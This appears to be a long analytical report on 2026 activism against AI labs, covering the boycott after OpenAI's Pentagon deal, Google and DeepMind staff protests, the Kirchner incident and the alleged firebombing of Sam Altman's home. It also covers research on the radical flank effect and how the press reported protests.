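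On Monday 2 March OpenAI announced new contract wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance and explicitly covers personal information bought from brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the models without a further agreement. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Sam Altman had himself approached a Pentagon official to rework the contract. He told employees that the rushed deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". The two sides had not yet formally signed the new wording.

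About three dozen people protested outside OpenAI on Tuesday. Their protest cannot have caused a change that the company announced on Monday, but Platformer reported later that week that OpenAI was negotiating for further safeguards.

The new clause closed the gap that critics had complained about most, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room to dispute whether it covers surveillance that the Pentagon could describe as incidental. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled explanations raised further doubts about how far the company would go to please the government. The March additions did not change the weapons clause, which forbids the models from directing weapons independently only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI responded that its models would run only in the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

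### How many users left, and for how long

QuitGPT's own total rose from 17,000 to more than 1.5 million by 2 March. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported 2.5 million, and by June the total was four million. Farrant (2026) explained that the 1.5 million included anyone who had shared a boycott message or signed up on the website, so it does not show how many people cancelled. Nor does the June figure, which drew on signatures, "share counts on social media, and credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. Someone who signed the pledge, shared it twice and deleted the app might therefore be counted four times, and the total might include people who had never used ChatGPT. Even four million separate people would be less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

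Sensor Tower's data are independent of the campaign, but some of the figures are less dramatic than they sound. Lee reported that ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday. Some of that drop was probably due to the weekend, since many people use ChatGPT for work, and the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Worldwide, daily use grew 3% on the Monday. Uninstalls are also a poor measure of lost income, because people can delete the app without cancelling their subscription, or cancel and keep the app. There seems to be no independent count of cancelled subscriptions.

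ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Futurism. ChatGPT had far more users in 2026 than in 2025, so uninstalls would have risen somewhat even without a boycott. The drop from March to April suggests that most of the extra uninstalls came within a few weeks of the deal.

Apptopia, another analytics firm, published a longer series in *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) and its later monthly editions. The series gives each chatbot's share of daily users among the seven largest apps in the United States.

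| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | About 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

It is hard to see any lasting effect of the boycott on ChatGPT's share. The share fell 3.3 percentage points in March, the first full month after the deal, but it had fallen just as much in February, nearly all of which came before the deal. The average loss since August 2025 was 2.5 points a month. In April the decline almost stopped. By June the app had a billion monthly users, according to The American Bazaar.

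Claude's gain was much larger and lasted at least through April, when Apptopia found that its share was still growing. Statcounter (2026), measuring how often people click through from a chatbot to a website, found that Claude's share more than doubled in March and slipped only slightly in April. Apptopia credited the February rise mainly to a better product and advertising, because Claude had been climbing since late January. That probably explains part of the rise, but it does not explain the sudden acceleration at the end of the month very well. Claude's American downloads jumped 37% on the day it lost its contract and another 51% the next day. Anthropic's refusal gave people a reason to try Claude, and many evidently liked it enough to stay.

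This is awkward for people who want a pause, because a boycott that sends customers to competitors can punish one lab's conduct but hardly slow the race. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude or Google's Gemini still pays for frontier models, or at least adds to the user numbers that attract investors. Most of the protesters Platformer interviewed outside OpenAI used AI regularly, and several were loyal to Claude.

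### Why OpenAI changed the wording

Altman was probably worried mainly about OpenAI's reputation and how much worse the reaction might get. Lost income can't have been the main reason. OpenAI's earlier Pentagon contract, from June 2025, was worth up to $200 million over a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). If the new one was worth about the same, some 830,000 Plus subscribers would have had to cancel for a full year to cost OpenAI as much, and by Monday nobody could have known whether anything like that would happen.

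The Decoder credited the changes to both the users who had left and the employees who had publicly questioned the deal. There is decent evidence that employees played a part. Altman wrote his message about the changes for staff before he posted it publicly. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said it had become clear over the weekend that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written in a leaked memo that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms because it cared about "placating employees". His opinion deserves less weight because he was a competitor involved in the dispute and later apologised for the memo's tone.

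Anthropic also influenced the outcome by refusing first, which let reporters compare the two companies' terms line by line and gave users another company to switch to.

QuitGPT's own contribution was probably small. The campaign had run for a month without a public response from OpenAI, and its numbers rose sharply only after the Pentagon deal was in the news. The new clause addressed a legal criticism about purchased data, whereas QuitGPT had been complaining about Brockman's donations and ICE. In September, activists were still asking OpenAI to drop its ICE contracts. The campaign did give angry users something to join and the press a number to report, which may have made the anger look more organised. I expect OpenAI would have changed the wording without the campaign, but I am much less sure it would have done so without the angry users.

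If the Pentagon had no plans to do what the clause forbids, it also gave up very little by agreeing to it. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

Research on earlier boycotts fits this account fairly well. In a 2008 study, the sociologist Brayden King used newspaper reports to identify boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005, and compared the companies that conceded with those that did not. Only a minority conceded, and companies were more likely to concede when the boycott received a lot of media attention and when their sales or reputation were already declining. The sample leaves out boycotts that no newspaper reported, so the true success rate was presumably lower.

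OpenAI met these conditions by March. The deal was major national news, ChatGPT had been losing market share for months, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. In early February, ChatGPT was already losing market share, but the boycott had much less coverage and achieved nothing. Comparing one company at two moments provides only weak evidence, but it agrees with King's result. It also suggests that organisers should focus less on sign-up numbers than on having a campaign ready when a scandal breaks.

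### Google's staff, from Maven to Nimbus

The best-known victory by technology workers came in 2018, when Google was supplying AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract and several resigned. Managers defended the contract at first, then decided not to renew it, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

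By contrast, Google kept its Project Nimbus contract despite employee protests. Google and Amazon won the contract, worth about $1.2 billion, in 2021 to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. Employees of both companies objected from the start. In April 2024 some of them occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all.

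Google had much more to lose from giving up Nimbus than from giving up Maven. Executives told staff that Maven was worth about $9 million, although internal emails showed that they hoped it would later bring in far more. The Maven contract was also due to expire, so Google only had to let it end. Israeli officials said in 2021 that the Nimbus terms barred the companies from cutting off services because of boycott pressure, so Google could have faced a lawsuit as well as losing a customer.

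Staff had also become easier to replace. In 2018 technology companies were competing fiercely for engineers, but by 2024 they had made large rounds of layoffs. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which has made it harder for employees to organise (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

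The protesters' tactics may also have mattered. A company can fire a few dozen employees for occupying an office much more easily than it can fire thousands for signing a petition. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) found some of the same factors in a larger set of cases. It analysed 43 disputes in which workers, campaigners or members of the public made demands of organisations that build or use AI. It found that the outcome depended partly on what the organisation would lose by conceding, whether it had an alternative, and how visible the coalition against it was. The paper selected well-documented cases, so it can't show how often such protests succeed. It also found that successes were often partial or reversible. Maven is one example, since Google removed its pledge on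 weapons and surveillance from its public website in February 2025.

### The 2026 Pentagon deal and the DeepMind union

More than 100 of Google's AI employees wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, during the Anthropic dispute, asking for the same limits that Anthropic had set, according to The Decoder. Two months later, Google let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a protest letter when the news leaked, and the number of signatories later reached about a thousand. Google replied in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

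Legal experts told Nolan that Google's terms looked weaker than OpenAI's. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said that Google had to adjust its safety filters if the government asked. This is fairly strong evidence that the reaction against OpenAI did not deter the rest of the industry, since Google's managers would presumably have asked for stricter terms if they had feared the same treatment. People who had left ChatGPT for Gemini in March might well have felt cheated, but Gemini is harder to boycott because Google builds it into Android phones and its search engine. The deal also received less publicity, and a DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had not heard of the letter.

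In early May, some of DeepMind's British staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its old weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body, and let staff refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU announced that 98% had voted in favour, but Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, noted that only the CWU's own members at DeepMind had voted. The union also spoke of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

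Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. The unions thought the talks went badly. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the official body that can order a ballot. Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. By December, Steinhorn reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that a vote was coming soon and would cover about 1,200 employees in London.

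Union recognition would give DeepMind's UK staff less control over military work than their demands imply. *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026) reports that Google described the request it turned down as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", which are the subjects that compulsory recognition normally covers in Britain. Managers would not have to negotiate about who buys Gemini. The right to refuse a project seems more achievable, because it concerns an employee's own duties. A recognised union would also make it harder for Google to punish dissenters individually, as it did after the Nimbus sit-ins.

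Nearly all of these disputes have been about military use. A thousand people at Google objected to the Pentagon deal, but even if a union won all its demands, they would not limit how fast DeepMind could train its next model.

### Resigning over the race

Protesters outside OpenAI in March chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked it on the street. A few days later Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics hardware, resigned over the Pentagon contract. According to Fortune (2026), Kalinowski objected to surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation, and thought the company had not deliberated enough. OpenAI played down the loss, telling The Decoder that Kalinowski had not led the whole robotics division and was not a researcher (*OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal*, 2026). There is no sign that the chant influenced the decision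 to resign.

Other employees protested without leaving. By 10 March, nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI had signed the open letter on military limits. Some employees of the two companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, in its dispute with the Pentagon.

Resignations over the race itself have been rarer. In January 2025 Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble". Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and said that neither was acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but thought it was trying its best.

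It isn't clear which of them did more good. A worried researcher who leaves quietly is likely to slow the lab slightly for a few months, until it hires a replacement who is probably less worried. The lab then has one fewer dissenter, which matters if staff ever try to organise a collective pause. A public resignation can make up for this by changing other people's minds. Coxon needed to persuade only one remaining colleague for Anthropic to have as many dissenters as before, and the news also brought PauseAI a record week of volunteer sign-ups. Each further resignation will probably do less, because reporters will lose interest and the most worried people will already have left.

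Protesters who tell employees to quit may be asking for the wrong thing. A research team that stopped work together and stated its conditions for returning would hurt a lab more than the same people leaving one by one, and the lab could get them back by making a concession. But the first few to stop would risk their jobs without knowing whether anyone would join them. Under the proposed pledge, staff would pause work once enough colleagues had signed, which would remove most of that risk.

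Employees may not keep this power for long. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was already shrinking technology companies' workforces and making internal protest harder. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". A lab that can hand more of its research to its own models will lose less when its researchers refuse to work.

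## Violence, threats and their effect on peaceful groups

Since November 2025, people at OpenAI have had reason to fear for their safety, and commentators disagree about how much protesters are to blame. News reports often group together four kinds of act that differ in how much harm they did and how closely a protest group was involved.

| Kind of act | Example | Link to a protest group |
|---|---|---|
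| Disruptive but non-violent protest | Blockades of OpenAI, 2024–25 | Stop AI planned them |
| Threat | Sam Kirchner's alleged threat to OpenAI staff, November 2025 | Stop AI had just expelled him |
| Violence by an insider | Kirchner's alleged assault on a fellow activist, the same week | He was still a member, and the group expelled him for it |
| Violence by an outsider | Firebomb at Sam Altman's home, April 2026 | The suspect had posted on two groups' public forums but had no role in either |

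### Sam Kirchner and the lockdown of OpenAI

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. A member of its communications team wrote on Slack that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", according to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Staff had to remove their badges before leaving the building and avoid wearing the company's logo.

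The man was Kirchner, Stop AI's 27-year-old co-founder, who should have been in court that day over the blockades. The previous Sunday, he had quarrelled with other members about the wording of the group's messages. That evening he demanded access to its money from Matthew Hall, the newly elected leader. When Hall refused, Kirchner punched him in the head, according to Hall. Goldman reported that Kirchner had also suggested giving up non-violence.

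Hall feared that Kirchner might buy a weapon and use it on people who work at AI companies. Stop AI kept him away from its funds, told the police and expelled him. In a public statement, the group said that Kirchner had accepted responsibility later on the day of the assault, and that members had not believed he was an immediate danger. On Friday morning they found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty, so they warned the major labs.

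It is unclear whether Kirchner ever threatened OpenAI directly. People who phoned the police that day said he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", but Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. The callers may have heard something the group had not, or they may have reported what they feared he would do as something he had said. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff that there was no sign of "active threat activity", and no attack followed. Police nevertheless warned that he could be armed and dangerous, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. He had left his laptop and phone behind and was still missing in July 2026.

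### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, of trying to kill Altman. He has pleaded not guilty. The most detailed account of the allegations is *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement. It alleges that at about 3:37 am on 10 April 2026, Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. It says he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters at about 5 am, struck the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a lighter and a jug of kerosene. Nobody was hurt at either place.

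He was also carrying a three-part document. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He wrote that if he was going to call on others to kill, he "must lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter for Altman to read if he survived.

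Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes firebombs. The explosives charge carries five to 20 years in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says prosecutors will treat the attack as domestic terrorism if they find that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The state charges are attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. He could face 19 years to life on those charges, according to The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*.

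His public defender, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime, at best" (Gold, 2026, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*). Ward later said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis made him eligible for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but Ward said the defence was not pursuing it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

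Police have also considered whether he had help. They were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report relayed by Maxwell (2026) in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. The call could easily have been innocent. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him.

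On the day of that discovery, police arrested two people who had allegedly fired shots from a car outside Altman's home. The authorities soon released both without charge, according to *How a fiery attack on Sam Altman's home unfolded*. No motive is known, so the shooting is weak evidence about opponents of AI, although some accounts treat it as a second attack on Altman.

### The suspect's links to PauseAI and Stop AI

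Some commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist". He had joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he held no role, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. Moderators had warned him about one message they found ambiguous. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reports that he used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

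He also joined Stop AI's online forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. According to Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of a health insurer.

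Most of these details about his membership come from the two groups, which had an interest in playing it down. But PauseAI volunteered the number of messages and admitted that a moderator had begun deleting them before colleagues realised that investigators might need them. The FBI named no protest group in its statement, though the statement was only meant to include enough evidence to justify an arrest. Based on what is known, Moreno-Gama used PauseAI's forum, but it would be misleading to call him one of its activists.

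### How the groups and OpenAI responded

PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute all condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's head, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Holly Elmore was flying to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and was asked about the firebomb when she landed. She told Goldman that her group was "being really smeared".

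PauseAI US already required volunteers to agree to its ban on violence and law-breaking. Organisers check placards and turn away any that could suggest violence, even a picture of blood, and one volunteer keeps the crowd from blocking the pavement. Stop AI has been less careful about tone. It ended its statement about Kirchner, a co-founder it feared might be armed, with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that hundreds of people had spent that day afraid that he would attack them.

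OpenAI said that it welcomed debate but that democracy had no place for violence against anyone, regardless of which lab they worked at or which side they took. Altman published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping to deter the next attacker. He wrote that fear of AI was justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy, told the San Francisco Standard that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at the company, publicly replied that lumping all critics together as "doomers" was bad for the debate. After reading Lehane's full remarks, Wolfe said that Lehane had also acknowledged legitimate reasons to question AI.

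### Whether talk of extinction incites violence

Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, was blunter than Lehane, writing that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

The Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that speech is incitement if the speaker intends it to produce lawless action almost immediately and it is likely to do so. Elmore appeared in a 2024 documentary with a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI", which falls far short of that test. Moreno-Gama's document, in which he called for killing executives, comes much closer to meeting it.

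Critics usually hold campaigners responsible in a looser sense. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence. But she argues that campaigners tell their followers, some of them young and anxious, that extinction is imminent, and that a few will turn to extreme action even if nobody asks them to. In her view, campaigners share the responsibility because they can foresee this.

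Campaigners do say this, and some of their listeners are clearly vulnerable. It is harder to know how much such talk contributed to the attack. Moreno-Gama wrote about extinction at length, which suggests that the idea at least shaped his choice of target. But if he was psychotic, he might have fixed on another frightening idea had he never read about AI. He could also have heard about the danger without protest groups, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all spoken about it in public.

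Even if warnings occasionally contribute to violence, the case for giving them still depends on whether they are true. If AI might kill everyone, staying silent for fear of how an unstable listener might react would put far more people at risk than speaking. Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker may have played a part in the attack, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Even if he is right, few people would conclude that magazines should stop criticising chief executives. Campaigners have much less excuse for exaggerating, though, and Stop AI's old claim that AGI would cause extinction with more than 99% probability is hard to defend on these grounds.

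After Kirchner disappeared, City Journal argued that the movement's beliefs provide a "moral rationale" for violence to someone already fixated on it. Kirchner had said that OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth", and Techdirt noted that he thought this justified almost anything he might do.

That belief leads to murder only if a person also thinks that killing is permissible to prevent such a disaster and that killing an executive would help prevent it. The second assumption is very implausible. OpenAI's board would appoint a new chief executive, the other labs would carry on, and politicians would be less willing to meet anyone who shared the killer's fears. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, writes that violence would be wrong even if it worked, and that nothing hurts the cause more. Even someone who accepts the most pessimistic forecast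 therefore has an overwhelming practical reason to reject violence, as well as the moral one.

This answers the objection logically, but a person in a mental health crisis may not follow the reasoning. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, does not blame the AI safety community for the attack. But he thinks people can easily misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

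### Whether peaceful groups make violence less likely

PauseAI argues that its existence lowers the risk of violence because frightened people will look for some way to act, and without organised groups they would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI similarly told Goldman that non-violent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

Moreno-Gama's case offers this argument little support. He had access to a peaceful group for two years but never took part in its campaigns. When Stop AI told him that talk of violence would get him banned, he left, and nobody there could watch what he did next. A ban keeps talk of violence off a forum, but it can also cut a troubled person off from people who might have talked him out of acting on it. A moderator who privately asked him why he wanted to know might have learned more.

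Kirchner belonged to a non-violent group, had often professed non-violence himself, and still allegedly attacked a colleague. But his friends noticed the change in him within days, refused him money, and warned the police and the companies. City Journal, which is otherwise very critical of Stop AI, credited the group for this. An angry man who belonged to no organisation might have gone unnoticed until he acted.

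Two failures are a poor test, because nobody can count the people whom a march or a volunteer job steered away from violence. Groups may also calm some members and frighten others further by surrounding them with people who expect to die soon. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, leans towards PauseAI's view. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed the unrestrained introduction of machines and turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

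Some of the violence and threats have nothing to do with extinction, and quieter talk about extinction would hardly have prevented them. Days before the attack on Altman, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and Gibson found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat. Researchers at Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative have recorded at least six cases in a year of local officials being threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres.

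### The radical flank effect

Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told Duffy that movements often produce a "radical flank", and that radical outbursts have sometimes made moderates more credible. The radical flank effect is the rise or fall in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by its more extreme ones. Support can rise because moderates look reasonable by comparison, or because officials would rather deal with them than with the radicals. It can fall if people think everyone in the movement is alike.

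The sociologist Herbert Haines, who did much to establish the term "radical flank effect", found in 1984 that moderate American civil rights organisations received more money from outside donors as black militancy and urban riots grew in the 1960s. But donations are only one measure of success, and Omar Wasow found that violent protests in the same decade moved white voters towards the Republicans.

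Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in two online experiments, published in 2022, one on animal rights and one on climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement. The researchers varied the second group's demands and tactics separately. People supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence, because the moderates then seemed less radical. Radical demands did not have this effect. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban would do little by itself to make PauseAI's proposed treaty look moderate.

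Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) studied a real campaign by the British climate group Just Stop Oil. In November 2022 its activists climbed the gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic over several days. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established, moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests, so other climate news may explain part of the rise.

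Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) found the opposite after real violence. Riots broke out in Barcelona in May 2016 midway through a survey, so the researchers could compare people interviewed before and after the riots began. Support for the 15-M movement, a largely peaceful campaign against austerity, was about 12 percentage points lower among those interviewed afterwards.

| Study | Radical act | What happened to the moderates |
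|---|---|---|
| Haines | Militancy and riots | Donations rose |
| Simpson, Willer and Feinberg | Property destruction and violence, in written descriptions | Support rose |
| Ostarek and colleagues | Disruption without violence | Support rose by about 3 points |
| Muñoz and Anduiza | Riots | Support fell by about 12 points |

The results of the experiments and the Barcelona survey may differ because participants in the experiments were told exactly which group had done what. People in Barcelona had to decide for themselves whether the rioters belonged to the movement, and many probably assumed they did. People may also react more calmly to a description of violence than to violence in their own city.

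### What carries over to protests against AI labs

The protests in the M25 study are the closest parallel to Stop AI's blockades, since both were disruptive and non-violent. But Just Stop Oil stopped traffic on one of Britain's busiest roads, while Stop AI's best-known blockade was at an office already closed for the weekend. Most people never heard about that blockade, so it probably did not change anyone's opinion of PauseAI.

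The attack on Altman was national news, and the danger is that the public will confuse peaceful groups with the attacker. Most British adults know Friends of the Earth and would not mistake it for Just Stop Oil. But PauseAI and Stop AI are small and new and have similar names, and commentators quickly described the suspect as a member of one of them. If people who can tell peaceful groups from violent individuals become 3 points more supportive of the groups, and everyone else becomes 12 points less supportive, the groups gain overall only if more than 80% of the public can tell the difference. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different countries and different kinds of act, but little-known groups seem very unlikely to reach 80%.

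Any benefit from the contrast would more likely go to organisations the public already knows, such as trade unions and consumer groups. They could ask for regulation and look moderate without anyone suspecting them of a link to the attack.

Within a week of the attack, McAdam judged that the movement as a whole was gaining "visibility and leverage". The visibility is obvious, but evidence that the attack brought leverage is harder to find. The peaceful protests did not collapse. Stop the AI Race's July march was at least as large as its March one, but the attack could still have kept some people at home, since the large amount of other AI news in between could have raised turnout.

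## Effects on news coverage and public opinion

The attack on Sam Altman's home was national news, but publicity helps a campaign only if it conveys some of the campaign's message. News stories may omit what the protesters want, and readers who learn what they want may still disagree. When an investigator handed Altman a subpoena on stage, Quartz's headline identified Altman and the location but didn't mention that the case was about human extinction.

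A protest can get coverage, get its demand reported, and change what readers think, but success at one doesn't guarantee the others. Researchers can check the coverage using news archives alone, but they need a survey or an experiment to find out whether an article persuaded anyone.

### How reporters treated four kinds of protest

Many people read only the headline, so headlines are a rough but fair test of how much of a demand gets through.

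| Protest | Report | What the headline conveyed of the demand |
|---|---|---|
| March, San Francisco, March 2026 | Campbell; Tech Newsday | A pause |
| March, San Francisco, July 2026 | Hindustan Times | "AI regulation" |
| March, San Francisco, July 2026 | Hunter | Nothing |
| Blockade, February 2025 | Fox LA | Only the group's name, Stop AI |
| Arrest of a blockader, December 2025 | KQED | Nothing |
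| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | The San Francisco Standard | "An end to AI" |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Waite | The wish to prevent a "catastrophe" |
| Start of Kaufmyn's trial, June 2026 | Gazetteer SF | Only the group's name |
| Kaufmyn in jail, August 2026 | Democracy Now! | Superintelligence threatens humanity |

Marches did fairly well at getting their demands reported, probably because an orderly march gives reporters little else to write about. But the demands were not always reported accurately. The July marchers officially demanded a conditional pause, which coverage described as "AI regulation", a much milder demand.

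Reporters covering a blockade have arrests, charges and a chained door to describe, so they can easily leave the reasons for it until further down the page. Fox LA's headline included a demand only because the activists had named their group after it. PauseAI and Stop the AI Race also have names that state their demands, so a headline that names either group includes its demand.

A trial gives reporters a better reason to explain the protesters' argument, since the necessity defence depends on how dangerous AI is. It also gives them several events to report, from the subpoena to the sentence. But the attention required a large personal sacrifice, since most of it came only once Kaufmyn was on her way to jail.

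Nine headlines are too few to show that one tactic reliably gets better coverage than another. The marches also benefited from their timing, because AI was much bigger news in 2026 than when Stop AI chained OpenAI's doors.

### A press conference and a hunger strike

On the morning Kaufmyn's trial began, about 20 members of Stop AI held a press conference on the steps of San Francisco's City Hall. They had emailed a press release to news outlets, but only Gazetteer SF came. Nine months earlier, Guido Reichstadter had held a hunger strike outside Anthropic while two men fasted in London. Reporters in both cities interviewed the strikers, and Reichstadter "made headlines", according to Gazetteer SF. Turnout clearly does not explain why the hunger strikes got more coverage.

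Timing explains some of the difference in coverage. The court had ordered Kaufmyn only the previous Thursday to appear, so the group had little time to attract attention, and reporters had only that hour to cover the event. Reichstadter's fast lasted 30 days, which gave them more chances. When a reporter from The San Francisco Standard came on a Friday to watch him call Michaël Trazzi in London, Trazzi had already stopped fasting, so the newspaper covered a call with the remaining London striker the next morning instead.

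The hunger strike was also a better news story than the opening of the trial. Readers could wonder whether Reichstadter would collapse or Dario Amodei would come down to meet him, whereas little happens on the first day of a trial. Fasting outside an AI lab was new in September 2025, but by June 2026 the blockade was sixteen months old and Stop AI had been making the same argument for two years.

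Stop AI made national news in December 2025 over Sam Kirchner's disappearance. Even the one reporter at the press conference asked about Kirchner and gave him two paragraphs. The activists had hoped to talk about the danger from AI but ended up appealing to their missing colleague to get in touch.

Stop AI's demand was reported more accurately than Trazzi's. Gazetteer SF correctly reported that the group wanted a full stop to work on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The San Francisco Standard listed Reichstadter's demands in detail, but its headline said all the strikers were calling for an end to AI, which made Trazzi's demand seem far more extreme than it was. The article also said that both Trazzi and Reichstadter wanted a halt if other companies paused too, but Reichstadter had set no such condition.

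### The protest paradigm

News researchers use the term "protest paradigm" for a style of reporting that makes protesters look odd or dangerous and leaves out their reasons. Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee described it in 1984 in a study of Hong Kong newspapers. Douglas McLeod and James Hertog later wrote that reporters who follow this pattern usually concentrate on appearance and disruption, take their facts from police and officials, and suggest that the public disapproves.

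Welborn (2026) posted a hostile account of the San Francisco march of 17 September 2026, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, by Leslie Eastman of the conservative site Legal Insurrection. Eastman compared the marchers' warnings to earlier episodes of "mass hysteria" and took their custom T-shirts as a sign that the movement was not grassroots. She also gave the wrong day for the march. But she quoted the New York Post, which had reported that the marchers wanted city officials to declare an emergency over AI, so her readers learned of the demand through an article that mocked it.

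Platformer's report on the March protest outside OpenAI over its Pentagon contract was much more sympathetic to the protesters, but it also had plenty of odd details. It opened with a chant about a robot war and introduced an organiser in a cardboard mask who called himself "The Last Friendly Robot". A retired teacher pointed anxiously at a placard showing Altman posing with the Terminator, and the reporter had to tell him that AI had generated the picture.

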